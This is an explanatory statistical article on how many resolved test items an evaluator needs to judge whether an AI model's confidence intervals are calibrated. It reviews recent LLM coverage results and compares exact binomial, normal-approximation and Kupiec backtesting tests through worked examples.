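# How many test items it takes to show that an AI model's confidence intervals are calibrated

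## What it means for a stated interval to be calibrated

A confidence interval is a range of values with a percentage attached, such as "between 90 and 140 million ounces, with 90% confidence". AI models produce such ranges when people ask them for numbers that nobody knows yet, sometimes without being asked for a range. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that models like GPT-5.1 answer a question about the population of Montreal in 2027 with an interval. A model is *calibrated* if its intervals contain the true value as often as the stated percentage implies. If it gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Checking this requires true values to compare against, and few ever become available in high-stakes work, so it matters how many comparisons are enough to tell a calibrated model from a miscalibrated one.

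(Statisticians often keep the name "confidence interval" for a range around an estimated parameter, and call a range for a single outcome a "prediction interval". Researchers who test AI models use both names for the second thing.)

### From an interval to a count of misses

Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven language models 1,000 questions. One question asked for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces, and the model had to give a lower and an upper bound at 90% confidence. The true figure turned out to be 117.6, so an interval from 90 to 140 would have contained it, but one from 130 to 180 would not. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe another way to get an interval, in which the evaluator asks the model the same question many times and, for a 90% interval, cuts off the lowest and highest 5% of the answers.

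Each such question is an *item*, and it *resolves* when the true value becomes known. The stated percentage is the *nominal level*. An item is a *miss* if the true value lies outside the interval and a hit otherwise. The evaluator records only hits and misses, not how far outside the interval the true value fell.

*Coverage* is the share of true values that the intervals contain. Observed coverage is that share in the sample, while true coverage is the share over an endless run of similar items, which can't be observed directly. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals on sixty items and eleven of them miss the true value. Observed coverage is 49/60, or about 82%. A calibrated model would average six misses in sixty, so either this model's true coverage is below 90% or the model is calibrated and the extra misses are due to chance. A calibration test is used to decide between those two explanations.

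Intervals that are too narrow for their nominal level miss too often. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, named this *overprecision* to distinguish it from overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others, which psychologists had also called overconfidence. Overprecision is very common in people, whose 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Language models show it too. In *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals covered 46% of the true values. The opposite fault, *underprecision*, is giving intervals so wide that they miss too rarely.

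Intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are too wide seldom do equal harm. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives the example of a robot near a cliff. If the robot estimates that it is 1.5 metres from the edge and its interval is too narrow, it may drive over. If the interval is too wide, it only stays further away than it needs to. Valentin therefore recommends tests that reject only overprecision. That seems right for the robot, but less so where caution can also do harm, as when a very wide interval for a drug's toxic dose keeps a useful treatment from patients.

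### Why one item proves almost nothing

After one item, observed coverage is either 0% or 100%, even for a calibrated model. A calibrated model's 90% intervals miss a given item with probability 10%. If a second model's 90% intervals have a true coverage of only 70%, they miss with probability 30%, so a miss is three times as likely from the second model. A miss is therefore some evidence of poor calibration, but an evaluator who rejected every model that missed its one item would reject a tenth of the calibrated ones. A hit is weaker evidence, because its probability is 90% for the first model and 70% for the second. An evaluator who started with even odds between the two would still see a 44% chance, after a hit, that the model was the badly calibrated one.

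Ten items give only weak evidence of calibration. The calibrated model has no misses in ten with probability 35%, exactly one with probability 39%, and two or more with probability 26%. The model with 70% coverage has at most one miss about 15% of the time. Valentin shows the same problem by simulating a forecaster that is calibrated by construction. With ten forecasts per run, it looked too cautious in some runs and overconfident in others.

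### Accuracy and sharpness

A model's intervals can be calibrated even when its best guesses are inaccurate. Suppose a model's best guess for a river's peak level is always 20 centimetres too high. Nine in ten of its intervals can still contain the true level if they extend far enough down. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, check bias and coverage separately because a method can have either problem without the other. Bias causes misses when the intervals are too narrow to compensate for it. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) lists two causes of low coverage, intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are in the wrong place. Wider intervals would raise coverage in either case, and the number of misses alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

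Narrower intervals are *sharper*. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and used a small simulation to show why calibration alone is too weak a goal. On each occasion, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ, and its 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always gives the same forecast, based on the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. Its 90% interval is about 4.7 units wide. Both forecasters miss exactly 10% of the time in the long run, so counting misses can't distinguish them, though any user would prefer the ideal forecaster.

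As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses, but it gives the user no information. A test for underprecision would eventually expose a model that always gave this interval. A worse model would pass if it gave infinite intervals on nine items in ten and an absurdly wrong single value on the tenth, because its true coverage would be exactly 90%. Users therefore need to look at the widths of the intervals as well as the misses.

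### Right on average, wrong on each kind of item

That last model is an extreme case of something quite ordinary. Suppose a model estimates the costs of a hundred building projects, with 90% intervals, and the record comes out like this:

| Kind of project | Items | Misses | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Tunnels | 50 | 9 | 82% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90% |

Coverage over all hundred items matches the stated level exactly, but the road intervals look too wide and the tunnel intervals too narrow. A firm that builds only tunnels would find the true cost outside the interval nearly one time in five. Statisticians call calibration over the whole mixture *marginal* (or average) calibration, and calibration within each kind of item *conditional* calibration. Valentin considers this cancelling of errors the worst failure for safety when the intervals are too narrow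 on the items where the model's stated uncertainty is lowest, because users will rely on those most.

Real models' coverage varies by kind of item. Qin and Andriushchenko found that most models' intervals covered over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000. Some of that drop may come from sorting items by their true values. Even a calibrated model will miss more often among items whose values turned out surprisingly large, because those values are more likely to exceed the upper bound. Sorting by something known beforehand is safer, such as the topic or, as Valentin does, the uncertainty the model reports.

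Sorting sixty items into five equal groups leaves twelve in each, hardly more than the ten from which we could conclude little above. Every group can also be divided further, with no natural place to stop. Haußmann and colleagues note that correct coverage for every possible input is generally unattainable without further assumptions. In practice, an evaluator can check average coverage and perhaps coverage in two or three groups that matter to the user.

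### Error bars around a model's score

Evaluators also calculate their own intervals around a model's test score, separate from any intervals the model states. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the usual formula gives an error bar from about 72% to 88%. This interval estimates the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions.

Few benchmark papers report such error bars. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. These error bars are also harder to check than an interval about the silver market's deficit, because the deficit is eventually reported, while a model's true score is its score on infinitely many questions, which nobody can measure directly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*,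 avoided this problem by simulating tests with true scores they had set and counting how often the error bar contained the true score. With 100 questions per test, 95% error bars from the usual formula contained it 92.5% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow. Misses are counted the same way for these error bars as for intervals about silver, so the same coverage tests apply wherever someone can learn the true score.

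### Why resolved items are scarce

An evaluator can generate as many test items as they like in a simulation, but real-world items can be scored only once their outcomes are known, which takes longest for the quantities people worry about most. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity put 172 questions to 169 experts and practised forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of those questions have known outcomes so far, and the next wave resolves in 2030. Evaluating an AI model's forecasts on the same questions would require the same wait.

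Forecasts of rare events take even longer to check. One of the tournament's open questions is how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will occur by 2030. Both groups of forecasters expected about two, but the question takes eight years to resolve and provides only one test item. Many of the questions that did resolve were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the institute found that a simple rule of predicting "no change" did well on them. Such items provide little evidence about a model's intervals for years when these events do happen, because any interval that includes "nothing happened" counts as a hit.

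Sometimes the answer exists but only an expert can supply it. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract.

Old test items are unsafe because public answers end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the official solution, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some of the 500 public programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that has seen the answer can give a narrow interval around it and score a hit, so leaked items can make an overprecise model look calibrated. Qin and Andriushchenko guarded against this by using 1,000 questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026 and testing only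 models whose training data ended before September 2025. This precaution works, but the same questions are no longer safe for testing models with later training data.

### The same problem in banks

Banks have worked with short records of misses since the 1990s. They use *risk models* to estimate how much their trading portfolios might lose. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a bank should exceed only with a stated small probability, according to its risk model. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) gives the example of a 1% one-day VaR of $10 million, which means that losses should exceed $10 million on one day in a hundred. This amounts to a 99% interval with a single bound. A day with a larger loss is a miss, which banks call an exception, exceedance or violation. Comparing past VaR figures with the losses that followed is called *backtesting*, and regulators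 tie a bank's capital requirement to the result. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct 1% VaR should produce two or three exceptions on average. But it has an 8% chance of producing none, and many VaR figures that are somewhat wrong could also produce none.

Any test on so few misses can reject calibrated intervals or fail to reject miscalibrated ones. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of the first error. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects intervals that are miscalibrated by a stated amount. With a fixed number of items, an evaluator can improve one only by worsening the other. With ten items and 90% intervals again, a rule that rejects the model at two or more misses has a false-alarm rate of 26%, and a power of 85% if the true coverage is 70%. Raising the threshold to three misses lowers the false-alarm rate to 7%, but it also lowers power to 62%.

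With more items, a test can reject calibrated intervals less often and expose miscalibrated ones more often. Campbell cites a calculation by the economist Paul Kupiec for a bank that understates its 1% value-at-risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, and exceeds the reported figure on 3% of days. A standard test has a 65% chance of exposing the error with one year of data and about a 90% chance with two. The chance also depends on the size of the error. A rule that rejects calibration after three or more misses in ten items has a 62% chance of exposing intervals whose true coverage is 70%, but only an 18% chance if their true coverage is 85%.

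## Choosing how large an error the test must catch

Large coverage errors take far fewer items to detect than small ones, so the evaluator has to decide how large an error matters before calculating how many items to collect. Errors that researchers have already measured in language models are a sensible starting point, because they show what a new model might plausibly do. These errors vary a lot with the model, the kind of question and how the question is asked.

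### Early results: coverage that ignored the requested level

*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi et al., 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both long superseded, on 6,926 questions with numerical answers. Each prompt asked for a lower and an upper bound at a set confidence level, from 60% to 95%. On questions about company finances, GPT-3.5-turbo's 95% intervals contained the right answer about 6% of the time. The best results came from GPT-4o-mini on general-knowledge questions, when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Even then, coverage did not rise with the requested confidence level: the 60% intervals contained 81% of the answers and the 95% intervals contained 80%.

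Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the requested confidence level and the length of the interval. This is weak evidence on its own, and less convincing than the unchanging coverage, because the answers ranged from single digits to trillions and a few enormous intervals could hide any effect of the level.

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues found that coverage was also flat at higher nominal levels. They tested small models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten, and the prompt asked for bounds in the same form. On average, the 99% intervals covered 65% of the answers. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals covered 63% of the answers, its 95% intervals covered 59%, and its 99% intervals covered 64%.

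Epstein and colleagues explain this by assuming that a model uses only part of its uncertainty at a time. Everything the model has learned implies a certain spread of possible answers, but on each query the model treats a random slice of that spread, with a fixed share of the total probability, as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 66% of the probability, a 99% interval taken from it holds 99% of that, or about 65%, and no requested level can push coverage above 66%. The same slice implies 59% coverage for 90% intervals, which is not far from GPT-4o-mini's 63%. But a model that ignored the requested level would also have flat coverage, so these results don't establish which explanation is correct.

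They also brought coverage close to the nominal level with *conformal* adjustment, which widens the intervals by an amount learned from other questions with known answers. Even without this adjustment, coverage of GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals rose from 63% to 85% when they calculated the intervals from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of asking it for bounds. A coverage test therefore applies to a model together with the method used to obtain its intervals.

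### Models tested in 2026

Later models widened their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not enough. In the benchmark that Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave wider intervals at 95% than at 80%, but their coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose. In the main test, eleven models could search an archive of about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval for each of 1,000 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 the lowest, 61.5%. Several models covered fewer than half of the true values above 100,000. Coverage again depended on the prompt. GPT-5.4 covered 75.3% of the true values when the prompt specified a 90% level and 68.2% when it specified none.

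Two studies from November 2026 found much smaller errors in the strongest models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked the models to predict results that came out after their knowledge cutoffs. The prompt asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which bound an 80% interval. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 65.3% of the reported effects. The other five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had coverage between 74.7% and 82.9%, and Vivalt could not reject a true coverage of 80% for any of these five.

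This is weaker evidence of calibration than the number of questions suggests. Each model answered between 862 and 1,459 questions, but they came from only 21 to 36 papers, and a model that misjudges one result in a paper will probably misjudge others. GPT-5.1's shortfall of 15 percentage points was large enough to detect, but a shortfall of 5 points was not.

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) used a simulator to avoid waiting for outcomes. In October 2026 they asked ten models for 80% intervals for the effects of changes, such as cutting staff or adding an AI voice agent, at 14 simulated bank call centres. The simulator supplied the true value of each of the roughly 500 effects. Coverage was 80–100% for the leading forecasters, the best of which was GPT-6 Astra, so their intervals were if anything too wide. Coverage was often only 11–50% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.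 Models with higher coverage in the simulation also tended to have higher coverage on 33 real organisational changes (rank correlation 0.78), which suggests that simulated items can help show which models need a closer look.

A model whose intervals are well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another. GPT-5.5 was among the five models that came close to 80% coverage in Vivalt's test, but in *CausalDS*, where models estimate causal effects from data files, its intervals missed often enough to lower its ranking on the harder of two exams. *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports that models' 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained the true result between 46% and 54% of the time. No single figure describes how well calibrated current models are, so an evaluator should look for results on questions like their own.

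A low coverage figure helps in sizing an error only if the ranges have a nominal level to compare it with. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to predict how well four algorithms would score on 13 datasets. The predicted ranges contained the algorithm's true average score in 15.9% of 1,664 comparisons. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%, barely above the 36.5% for ranges picked at random. These are clearly poor predictions, but the ranges had no nominal level for the average score. Each range was averaged from three prompts, and only one of the prompts mentioned a level, asking for a range that captures 95% of typical outcomes. Even that prompt did not set a 95% level for the average, because a range that holds 95% of an algorithm's individual runs should contain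 their average almost every time.

### From coverage to width

Coverage figures at different nominal levels are hard to compare. For example, it isn't obvious whether 65% coverage from 99% intervals is worse than 46% coverage from 80% intervals. One way to put them on the same scale is to work out how much wider the intervals should have been.

Assume that the model's errors, meaning the differences between its best guesses and the true values, follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Assume too that the model's intervals would be right if the standard deviation of those errors were *s*, and that the actual standard deviation is *k* times *s*. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.576 standard deviations of the centre, so a 99% interval extends 2.576*s* on each side of the best guess. If the interval covers only 65% of the true values, it must extend only 0.935 actual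 standard deviations, because 65% of values lie within that distance. These are the same length, so 2.576*s* = 0.935*ks*, and

k = 2.576 / 0.935 ≈ 2.8.

The errors are 2.8 times as spread out as the model claimed, and the intervals should have been 2.8 times as wide. For 90% intervals with 79% coverage, the two distances are 1.645 and 1.254, so *k* is about 1.3. The same division gives the rest of this table:

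| Models | Source | Nominal level | Observed coverage | Spread of errors relative to the claim (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models of 2024–25, average | Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Vivalt | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 |
| Five other models, up to GPT-6 Astra | Vivalt | 80% | 74.7–82.9% | 0.9–1.1 |
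| Forecasts of machine-learning experiments | *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 46–54% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Invented example, 11 misses in 60 | | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |

The conversion can show that two results are similar even when their coverage figures differ. GPT-5.1's 90% intervals contained the true value 74.6% of the time in Qin and Andriushchenko's test, and its 80% intervals did so 65.3% of the time in Vivalt's, but *k* is about 1.4 in both. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent, with a *k* of about 1.5 on the news questions and close to 1 on the economics experiments.

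These factors are only as precise as the measured coverage used to calculate them. In the invented example, eleven misses in sixty would be compatible with any factor from about 1.0 to 1.6.

They also depend on the errors being normally distributed. Real errors often have *heavy tails*: most are modest, but a few are enormous. Such errors are commonly modeled with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the errors follow it, intervals that cover 65% need to be 5.3 times as wide to cover 99%, instead of 2.8 times. Intervals that cover 79% need to be 1.5 times as wide to cover 90%, instead of 1.3 times. The assumption matters much more for 99% intervals than for 90% intervals because their ends lie further out, where the two distributions differ most.

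When errors have heavy tails, a model's intervals can be too wide at one confidence level and too narrow at another. Suppose a model has the right standard deviation for its errors but assumes they are normal, when they follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its 90% intervals would cover 93.5% of true values, while its 99% intervals would cover only 97.9%, missing about twice as often as they should.

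The intervals may also be in the wrong place. A 90% interval of the right width covers only 79% if its centre is off by 0.8 standard deviations, the same coverage as a well-centred interval that is too narrow by a factor of 1.3. In one comparison in *Predictive Credit*, the intervals for a model's accuracy doubled in width, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If the errors had been normal and centred on zero, doubling every interval would have raised coverage to about 90%. Presumably either most of the extra width went to intervals that already contained the true value, or the intervals were badly centred. So *k* is a good measure of how serious a shortfall is, but multiplying every width by *k* may not fix it.

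### The smallest error worth catching

An evaluator could design the test to detect errors as large as those earlier models made. A test that reliably detects 79% coverage would have caught every model in Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark. But a model with a true coverage of 85% might still pass, and whether that is acceptable depends on how people use the intervals.

A builder who starts forty projects a year might set aside enough money for each to cover the upper end of the model's 90% interval for its cost. If the model is calibrated and its misses fall equally on both sides, 5% of projects, or two a year, will cost more than that. Each overrun forces the builder to take an emergency loan, which adds $2 million in costs. The builder could pay engineers $2 million a year to check the estimates, assuming their checks would prevent any overruns beyond the expected two. The engineers are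 worth paying once the model's errors cause one extra overrun a year, which happens when 7.5% of projects exceed the upper bound. If as many fall below the lower bound, the interval's true coverage is 85%.

So the smallest error worth catching here is a drop in coverage to 85%. The 5 points between that and the nominal 90% are the *tolerance*, the shortfall the builder agrees beforehand to treat as harmless. This tolerance allows errors up to about 1.14 times as spread out as the model's intervals imply.

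The higher the stakes, the smaller the error the test must catch. If each overrun cost $10 million, the engineers would pay for themselves at a true coverage of 89%, and a test able to detect that would need more than twenty times as many items. If no more items are available, the builder may have to accept a test that can reliably detect only larger errors, but should not then treat a pass as showing that the model is good enough. With sixty items, a test for overprecision with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% has an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage of 78%, but only a 28% chance of detecting the 85% at which the builder starts to lose money.

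### One-sided and two-sided tests

A *one-sided* test looks for miscalibration in one direction only, usually overprecision. A *two-sided* test rejects the model for too many misses or too few. The builder's case favours a one-sided test, as Valentin's robot near the cliff did, because intervals that are too narrow lead to emergency loans, while intervals that are too wide leave some money idle in reserve.

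Testing only for too many misses makes the test better at detecting them, because the evaluator can use the whole permitted false-alarm rate in that direction. With sixty 90% intervals and a limit of 5%, a one-sided test rejects the model at eleven or more misses. The usual two-sided test allows 2.5% in each direction and rejects at twelve or more misses, or at one or none. The model in the invented example had eleven misses, so only the one-sided test rejects it. If the true coverage is 80%, the one-sided test has a 68% chance of rejecting the model, compared with 55% for the two-sided test.

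The argument for a two-sided test is strongest when people use the intervals to choose between options. Vivalt considers a decision-maker who wants the most promising tenth of a set of interventions. Ranking them by the 90th percentile of the forecast instead of its mean would replace between 21% and 40% of the choices. If some intervals are too wide, their 90th percentiles will be too high, and the decision-maker will pick those interventions over better ones. Vivalt also suggests directing new research to questions where the models' forecasts are most uncertain. If the intervals are too wide, researchers would end up studying questions that hardly need more research.

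A manager who read the forecasts in *RehearsalBench* and hired enough staff for the worst case in a needlessly wide interval could similarly end up paying people to sit idle. A one-sided test for overprecision would pass a model whose 80% intervals covered 100% of the effects, however much the idle staff cost.

A two-sided test with too few items can't detect underprecision. A calibrated model has no misses in twenty 90% intervals about 12% of the time, so even a perfect record on twenty items isn't enough to show underprecision at a 5% false-alarm rate. A perfect record on sixty items would be strong evidence of underprecision, since a calibrated model would have one only about once in 550 tests.

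The evaluator can divide the false-alarm rate unequally. Allowing 3.5% for overprecision and 1.5% for underprecision gives a test on sixty items that rejects at eleven or more misses, or at one or none, with a total false-alarm rate of 4.8%. This test is as good at catching overprecision as the one-sided test above, and it can also catch severe underprecision. It matches the one-sided test only because misses come in whole numbers and the one-sided test was using just 3.4% of its permitted 5%. With other numbers of items, an unequal split will usually be somewhat worse at catching overprecision than a one-sided test, but it is a reasonable choice when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

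### Why these choices must come before the outcomes

An evaluator who already knows the outcomes can often choose a test that gives the verdict they want. For example, when GPT-4o-mini answered the general-knowledge questions in Bahaj and colleagues' study with step-by-step prompting, its coverage was 81.2% at a nominal level of 60%, 80.9% at 80% and 79.6% at 95%. Someone who chose the nominal level after seeing these results could report that the model was much too cautious, almost perfectly calibrated or badly overprecise.

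Choosing the test's direction after seeing the results raises the false-alarm rate. If an evaluator checks whether there are more or fewer misses than expected, then runs a one-sided test in that direction with a 5% false-alarm rate, the real rate can approach 10% because a calibrated model can now fail in either direction. An evaluator who likes the model can also protect it by switching to the usual two-sided test after seeing, for instance, eleven misses in sixty.

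The choice of items leaves the most room for bias, because there are so many ways to divide or discard them. If an evaluator tests five separate groups of items, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a calibrated model has a 23% chance of failing in at least one. Reporting only that group would make the model look overprecise on, say, transport questions. Discarding items can bias the result in either direction. An evaluator might discard a question because it is ambiguous or because the official figure doesn't quite match what was asked, and it is easier to find such faults when the model has just missed the question.

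Vivalt had to cut the possible items from 3,068 to 1,459, mostly because the published results did not match the questions closely enough. Reviewers judged the matches without access to the forecasts or their errors, so they could not favour hits over misses. An evaluator with sixty items can do the same by having someone who hasn't seen the intervals decide which questions count.

If the questions ask how many days repairs will take, the short repairs finish first, so an evaluator who stops early will have mostly small true values. A model that tends to underestimate would then look better than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing questions that will all resolve by the closing date, since a closing date alone would still leave out the longest repairs.

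It helps to leave a record that others can check. Before running any models, Siddiqui and Perera fixed the simulated banks, the scoring rules and the software, and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files. On 29 October 2026, they also wrote down what would count as agreement between the models' rankings on simulated and real changes, and they ran the main evaluation over the next two days. They settled the final set of 33 real changes only on 2 November, after they had the simulation results, and marked the check they added that day as late.

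## Counting the misses and testing the count

Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator counts the misses and calculates how often a calibrated model would have at least that many by chance. In the invented example, eleven of the sixty 90% intervals missed, whereas a calibrated model would average six.

### The exact binomial test

If the model is calibrated, each item has a 10% probability of being a miss. Suppose also that a miss on one item doesn't make a miss on another more likely, which may be false if the items are related. The probability that eleven particular items miss and the other forty-nine hit is then 0.1¹¹ × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 6 in 100 trillion. But there are about 343 billion ways to choose eleven items from sixty, so the probability of exactly eleven misses is about 2%.

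That 2% overstates the evidence against the model, because any exact count is fairly unlikely. Even the most likely count, six misses, has a probability of only 17%. The test therefore adds up the probabilities of every count from eleven to sixty.

| Misses in sixty | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 9 | 6.9% | 14.2% |
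| 10 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 11 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The 3.4% total for eleven or more misses is the *p-value*, the probability that a calibrated model would do at least this badly. An evaluator who chose a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% should reject the model. With ten misses the p-value would be 7.3% and the model would pass, so the result depends on a single item.

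A p-value of 3.4% doesn't mean the model has a 3.4% chance of being calibrated. Suppose the evaluator believed beforehand that the true coverage was either 90% or 80%, with even odds. Eleven misses are 6.4 times as likely at 80% coverage as at 90%, so the chance that the model is calibrated would still be 14%.

### Kupiec's test

*Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995) proposed the *proportion-of-failures* test, now the coverage test that banks use most. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the test as a comparison of two *likelihoods*, each the probability of the observed record of hits and misses under an assumed miss rate. The first uses the nominal rate, here 10%, and the second uses the observed rate, 11/60 or 18.3%, which makes the record most likely.

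If *x* of *N* items are misses and the nominal miss rate is *p*, Kupiec's statistic is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

LR = 2 × [ x × ln((x/N) / p) + (N − x) × ln((1 − x/N) / (1 − p)) ]

The first term covers the misses. Each miss is 1.83 times as likely at a rate of 18.3% as at 10%, and the logarithms of eleven such factors add up to 6.667. The second term covers the hits, which are slightly less likely at the higher miss rate. The forty-nine hits contribute −4.761. The statistic is therefore

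LR = 2 × (6.667 − 4.761) ≈ 3.81.

This means the record is about 6.7 times as likely at the observed rate as at the nominal one. Even a calibrated model's record will usually be somewhat more likely at the observed rate, because that rate is calculated from the record itself. With many items, a calibrated model's LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. This makes 3.84 the critical value for a 5% false-alarm rate. The example's LR is just below 3.84, with a p-value of 5.1%, so Kupiec's test doesn't reject the model.

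The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the nominal rate, and it grows as the difference between them increases in either direction. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, calculated it for four business lines of a large bank. One had nine exceptions to its 1% VaR in 873 days, almost exactly the expected number, and its LR was 0.008. Another had one exception in 623 days, when about six were expected. Its LR was 6.85, so the test rejected its VaR figures for having too few exceptions.

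### The normal approximation

A simpler test measures how many standard deviations the number of misses lies from its expected value:

z = (x − Np) / √(Np(1 − p)) = (11 − 6) / √5.4 ≈ 2.15

With many items, a calibrated model's *z* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The p-value here is 3.1%, so the test rejects the model. Some software calls this version the "binomial test". According to MathWorks' *Overview of VaR Backtesting*, the binomial test in its risk management toolbox uses the normal approximation, although exact probabilities are an option in principle.

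The distribution of misses has a longer upper tail, but the normal approximation treats it as symmetric. In a one-sided test, eleven misses have a p-value of 1.6% under the approximation, less than half the exact 3.4%. A z test would reject the model at ten misses, so the test's false-alarm rate is 7.3% instead of 5%.

The normal approximation gets worse as the expected number of misses falls. If the sixty intervals had a nominal level of 99%, a calibrated model would average 0.6 misses. Two misses would give a *z* of 1.82 and a one-sided p-value of 3.5%, but the actual probability that a calibrated model has two or more misses is 12%.

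### Why the tests disagree about eleven misses

An evaluator can compute an exact p-value for Kupiec's statistic instead of using the chi-square approximation. This means calculating LR for every possible number of misses from zero to sixty, then adding up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose LR is at least as large as the one observed. *Exact Finite-Sample Value-at-Risk Back-Testing* (Chen, 2025) provides free software that does this. In the example, the counts to include are eleven or more, with a total probability of 3.4%, and two or fewer, with 5.3%. The exact p-value is 8.7%, so the chi-square figure of 5.1% made the result look closer to rejection than it was.

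The table shows what each version of the test does with sixty items when the evaluator asks for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | p-value for eleven misses | Number of misses that leads to rejection | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, one-sided | 3.4% | 11 or more | 3.4% |
| z, one-sided | 1.6% | 10 or more | 7.3% |
| z, two-sided | 3.1% | 11 or more, 1 or fewer | 4.8% |
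| Kupiec with chi-square, two-sided | 5.1% | 12 or more, 2 or fewer | 6.8% |
| Kupiec with exact p-value, two-sided | 8.7% | 12 or more, 1 or fewer | 2.8% |

The exact one-sided test rejects the model and Kupiec's test doesn't, mainly because Kupiec's test also checks for underprecision. Eleven misses in sixty give an LR of 3.81 and two misses give 3.89, so a calibrated model can reach 3.81 by chance with either too many misses or too few.

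MathWorks advises using more than one criterion because every test has weaknesses. That is fine for exploring a model's record but risky for reaching a verdict. An evaluator who rejected the model whenever any of these five tests did would reject it at two or fewer misses and at ten or more, so a calibrated model would fail 12.6% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose the test's formula and direction before seeing the outcomes. An exact test is the best default, since a computer can calculate it instantly.

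### When there are no misses

Campbell writes that Kupiec's statistic is undefined when there are no misses, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou (2019), in *Backtesting VaR and ES under the magnifying glass*, also write that likelihood-ratio tests can't be calculated in this case. Berkowitz and colleagues, however, write that Kupiec's test can always be computed.

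Berkowitz and colleagues are right, provided that zero times the logarithm of zero counts as zero. This convention is sound: if the miss rate were zero, a record with no misses would have a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Chen's software gets the same result by replacing any number below 10⁻¹⁵ with 10⁻¹⁵ before taking its logarithm, as its guide, *ExactVaRTest-intro*, explains. The logarithm is then finite, and multiplying it by zero misses removes it. What remains is

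LR = −2N × ln(1 − p).

For sixty 90% intervals with no misses this is 12.6, far above the critical value, and the test rightly rejects the model for underprecision.

With fewer items, the statistic is still finite but the chi-square approximation is poor. Twenty 90% intervals with no misses give an LR of 4.21 and an approximate p-value of 4%, so Kupiec's test rejects the model. But a calibrated model has a 12% chance of producing no misses. It also has a 1% chance of producing six or more, which the test rejects too, so the false-alarm rate is 13% instead of the intended 5%.

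### Small samples at extreme levels

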